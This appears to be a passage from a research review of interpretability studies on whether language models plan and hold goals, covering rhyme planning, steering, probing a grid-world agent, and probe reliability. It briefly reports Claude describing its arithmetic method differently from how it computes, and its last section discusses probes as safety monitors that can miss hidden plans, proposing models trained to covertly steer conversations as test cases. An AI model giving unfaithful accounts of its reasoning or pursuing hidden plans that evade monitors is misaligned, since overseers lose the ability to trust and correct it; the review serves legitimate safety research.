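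In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for triangles and similar shapes in Gemma-2-9B as it processed ordinary text, without knowing what the hidden variables might be. The search produced 13 candidate groups of features. For five of them, position within the shape predicted upcoming tokens better than any single feature did. None of three randomly assembled groups passed this test, but edits using them worked about as well as edits using most of the real groups. Only one group, which seems to track grammatical person, did well on both tests, and Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

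In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) argue that language-model agents lack an explicit belief, based on how the agents are designed. Two histories that call for the same belief, such as "left, right, left" and a single "left" in the tiger problem, can differ as text, so the agent may act differently after each. When they replaced the history with an exact belief from a separate program, the model earned more reward on the tiger problem. This shows that the model benefits from an exact belief, but not that its activations lacked one. The LSTMs of Mikulik and colleagues also seemed to retain more than the counts they needed, yet they acted almost optimally.

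### Choosing the rhyme first

The best-known evidence of a plan in a language model comes from poetry. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability publication, that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses possible rhyme words before it writes a line. In their example, the model follows "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

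The researchers split the model's activations into features, components that each tend to be active for one recognisable thing. Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They made the model more likely to write "like", which leads up to the comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the middle of the line to suit it.

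They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. After a first line that ended in "light", injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The earlier words in the line lead up to "green", which would be unlikely if the edit had affected only the final token.

Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence of what the model normally does than injecting a word, because it removes something the model had computed by itself. Injection shows that a planned word can guide a line, even a word the model would not otherwise have computed. The study covers a proprietary model that outside researchers can't examine in the same way, and most of its evidence about planning comes from a few worked examples.

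A rhyme word is a single action several tokens ahead, so it is more like a goal than a sequence of planned actions. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" suggest that the model had more than one candidate, but the edits don't test whether it evaluates the consequences of each, as search would require.

### How general the rhyme finding is

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "sick" and of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the first average from the second, and multiplied the difference by 1.5. Adding the result at a single token made most models rhyme with "pain" about as often as they normally rhyme correctly.

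To test whether the middle of a line prepares for the rhyme, researchers deleted a couplet's first line and the last word of its second, then asked the models to fill in the missing word. The models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, although nothing showed that the line came from a poem. When the line had been written under steering towards a new rhyme, they chose a word with that rhyme about as reliably. Steering at the end of a question had a similar effect on answers. Steering a model from "eye" towards "heart" made it write "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun.

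The steering results are weaker evidence of planning ahead than they first appear. In most of the models, the edit worked only on the last word of the first line. That word carries the sound the model has to match, so changing its activations may make the model treat the first line as if it had ended in "pain". The model could still choose the rhyming word later. An edit at the line break is more informative, but it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line accounted for 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect in four examples.

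Planning was weaker in the smaller models, which Maar and colleagues say agrees with *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). How far ahead a model computes also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information about later outputs a model's computation contains before the first output. For sequences from an artificial grammar, the information was mostly about the next few tokens. For path-finding problems, it remained high for much later tokens, presumably because the first step of a path is hard to choose without working out later ones.

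### Plans as a by-product of prediction

A language model can hold information about later tokens without having computed it for that purpose. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu et al., 2024) distinguishes two explanations for such information. In pre-caching, the model computes something at the current token because it will be useful later, even though it doesn't help predict the next token. In the "breadcrumbs" explanation, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and the same information happens to be useful for later ones.

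Wu and colleagues compared the pre-caching and breadcrumbs explanations by training models so that errors on later tokens could not influence the computation at earlier ones. If ordinary models rely on pre-caching, this restriction should make them perform worse. It made little difference to small models such as GPT-2, a result that favours the breadcrumbs explanation. Pre-caching became more important in larger models. Wu and colleagues also built an artificial task that a transformer could solve only by learning to pre-cache.

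*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) adds evidence from Gemma 2, where features that owed more to pre-caching contributed less to a linear readout of tokens up to five places further ahead. The paper calls this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is strong evidence about what such readouts detect, so a probe's success at predicting the next few words is poor evidence of planning. The result is weaker evidence about rhymes at the end of a line, where edits have shown an effect.

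The two explanations also concern why training produced the information, and a by-product of training can still guide what the model writes. People who write poems often choose the rhyme early and build the line around it, so a model can predict their next word better if it also predicts the rhyme they have chosen. This prediction is a belief about the author's plan while the model reads someone else's poem, but it can work as a plan when the model writes, because each word the model predicts becomes its own next action. Plans are therefore harder to distinguish from forecasts in a language model than in a Sokoban agent, where the distinction is fairly clear. Only editing the information while the model is writing can show whether it guides the text.

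### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural evaluation, probes and interventions to study GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in text before answering. The model received a grid with one token per square and had to reach a goal square, choosing one move at a time. The researchers kept the whole grid visible, partly because the language-model agents they tried did badly when some of it was hidden.

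The agent chose an optimal move 97 per cent of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 79 per cent on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

Probes on the activations just before the agent began to reason recovered an approximate map. On 11-by-11 grids, a nonlinear probe identified 75.7 per cent of squares correctly and a linear one 39.1 per cent. The probes located the agent and the goal with an average error of less than two squares, but decoded the walls less accurately. After the agent had reasoned, the nonlinear probe's accuracy dropped from about 75 to 60 per cent.

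The researchers then asked whether errors in the map could explain the agent's mistakes. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded one. They take this as evidence that the agent often pursued the goal using an inaccurate map. But there are only four possible moves, and often two of them are optimal, so many wrong moves will be right on an inaccurate map by chance. Across all moves, the true grid explained the agent's choices slightly better than the decoded one (87 per cent against 83). To support the researchers' interpretation, decoded maps would have to explain the mistakes better than maps with random errors of the same size.

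A separate decoder predicted the next ten moves. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the agent reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards. Before the agent reasoned, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Random guessing is a low standard because an agent crossing open floor often repeats the same move, so repeating a correctly predicted first move would also beat 0.1 per cent.

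The interventions mostly failed. The researchers copied in activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Doing this in one layer, at the tokens where the probes had found the map, did not change the agent's moves. The moves changed only when activations were copied in all layers at once, either at the grid tokens or at the token just before the answer. Copying at the grid tokens comes close to giving the model a different grid, and copying at the token before the answer may only transfer a move that was already selected. So the study shows that the activations contain a rough map and some information about upcoming moves, but not that the agent uses either.

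### What made Sokoban easier

Four features of the Sokoban experiments helped researchers find plans, and most of them are missing when a language model reasons in text:

| In Sokoban | In a language model | What might replace it |
|---|---|---|
| The rules suggest which variables to look for | Rarely true outside games and puzzles | Planted variables, or features found without labels |
| Each square has its own patch of memory | Tokens follow the order of the text | Problems written with one token per item |
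| One finished episode labels every future move | Partly true, but the same prompt can have many continuations | Many sampled continuations, sorted by outcome |
| The network can compute repeatedly on an unchanged board | Every token the model writes changes its input | Fixed filler tokens, or comparisons between layers |

Writing a grid as text may not fully restore the square-by-square layout, because in most language models a token can receive information only from earlier tokens. The activations for a square in the top row can't depend on a wall in the bottom row, so they can't contain a route around it. Printing the grid twice would help, because every square in the second copy could draw on the whole of the first. Researchers could then probe each square's token in the second copy for the labels that Bush and colleagues used.

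Labels are easy to collect but harder to interpret than in Sokoban. Two continuations may follow the same plan in different words, and a single continuation doesn't show what else the model might have written. Maar and colleagues sampled 50 continuations of each first line and sorted them by rhyme. Sorting negotiations or computer programs by their underlying plans would take much more judgement.

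The loss of repeated computation matters because the best evidence that the DRC carries its plan forward was that its decoded plan improved while the board stayed the same. If a language model's decoded plan improves while it reasons, the cause may be the text it has just written. The closest equivalent of a thinking step would be to make the model write a fixed run of meaningless tokens, which would give it extra computation but no new information.

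Researchers can read a model's written plan without a probe, but what a model writes may not match how it computes. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the approximate size of the sum while another works out its last digit. When asked for its method, the model described the standard school method of carrying the 1.

### Why a plan is not yet a goal

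A plan specifies what an agent will do, while a goal explains why it would replace one plan with another. A robot vacuum cleaner's memory may contain a route to the kitchen because the robot is after dirt, because it wants to reach its charger, or because it always goes to the kitchen at noon. The route is the same in each case. To tell them apart, one has to change the situation:

- If someone blocks the route, a robot with a goal should find another way to the same result.
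- If the dirt moves to the bedroom, the plan should change to follow it.
- If the charger moves and the dirt doesn't, a robot that is after dirt should keep to its plan.
- If the robot needs to fetch a key only because a door is locked, it should ignore the key once the door is open.

Each of these changes can mislead when used alone. A robot may fail to find a new route because it navigates badly, even if it has the goal. Arghal and colleagues therefore compared grids of equal difficulty and judged the agent's moves against both its decoded map and the true map.

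They also tested GPT-OSS-20B with a key present. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves went towards the key. Its behaviour fits "reach the goal square" only approximately. They suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of the games described in its training data. One could test whether the key is a second goal or just a distraction by moving it further away or adding a penalty for picking it up, then measuring how much the agent gives up to get it.

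If a model has a goal, its response to an edited plan should also show it. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had a goal of rhyming and checked its plan against that goal, it should have rejected the injected word "green" after a line ending in "light". But it often ended lines with the injected words. Either the model doesn't check a planned word once it has chosen it, or the injection was too strong for the check to matter. Stopping the injection partway through the line could help distinguish these explanations, since the DRC often dropped a poor plan once the editing stopped.

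The most direct test would change only the representation of the goal. Mini and colleagues partly redirected their maze agent by changing the channels that track the cheese. An equivalent result in a language model would require a represented goal that produces different plans in different situations, and an edit to that goal that changes all the plans consistently. The theorem that generally capable agents contain a world model doesn't help here, because it concerns an agent's knowledge of its environment, not its goals. The case for calling the DRC a mesa-optimizer is also weakest here, since nobody has found an explicit objective in its activations.

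### False alarms and missed plans

Using a probe to detect planning can produce false positives or false negatives. False positives are most likely when the probe detects a forecast or a by-product of prediction, when the decoder is powerful enough to compute the answer itself, or when the researcher compares the probe only with random guessing. Levinson's randomly assembled groups showed that editing doesn't remove this risk. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for claims about a model's internal states. The proposed states must predict how the model moves between them on new data, and editing one state must have the specific effect that state implies.

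Even a fairly accurate probe produces many false alarms if the plans it is meant to detect are rare. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of replies that involve a hidden plan and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. If one reply in 1,000 involves such a plan, in 10,000 replies the probe flags 9 of the 10 real cases and about 500 replies with no hidden plan, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms are correct. That may be acceptable if an alarm only leads to a closer look, but not if it shuts the system down.

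Missed plans are harder to notice. The examples above include a belief that could be read only from all layers together, a map that a linear probe mostly could not read, and rhymes that, in most models, researchers could steer at one token but not at the next. In each case, a reasonable first attempt could have found nothing. A failed edit is also weak evidence that a model does not use a variable, as Emneby and colleagues show with a probe that was accurate but ineffective for editing. They recommend choosing the penalty on a regression probe by how well its edits work. Their theory covers probes for continuous quantities, and they leave classifiers, which most probing studies use, for later work.

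For safety monitoring, missing a plan is usually worse than a false alarm, so a probe that detects nothing should not count as evidence that a model isn't planning until someone has measured how often the probe misses plans that are known to exist. To create such cases, researchers could train a model to steer conversations towards a chosen outcome without mentioning it, then count how often the probe detects the plan. Trained-in plans may be easier to detect than plans that arise by themselves, so the measured miss rate would probably be too low.
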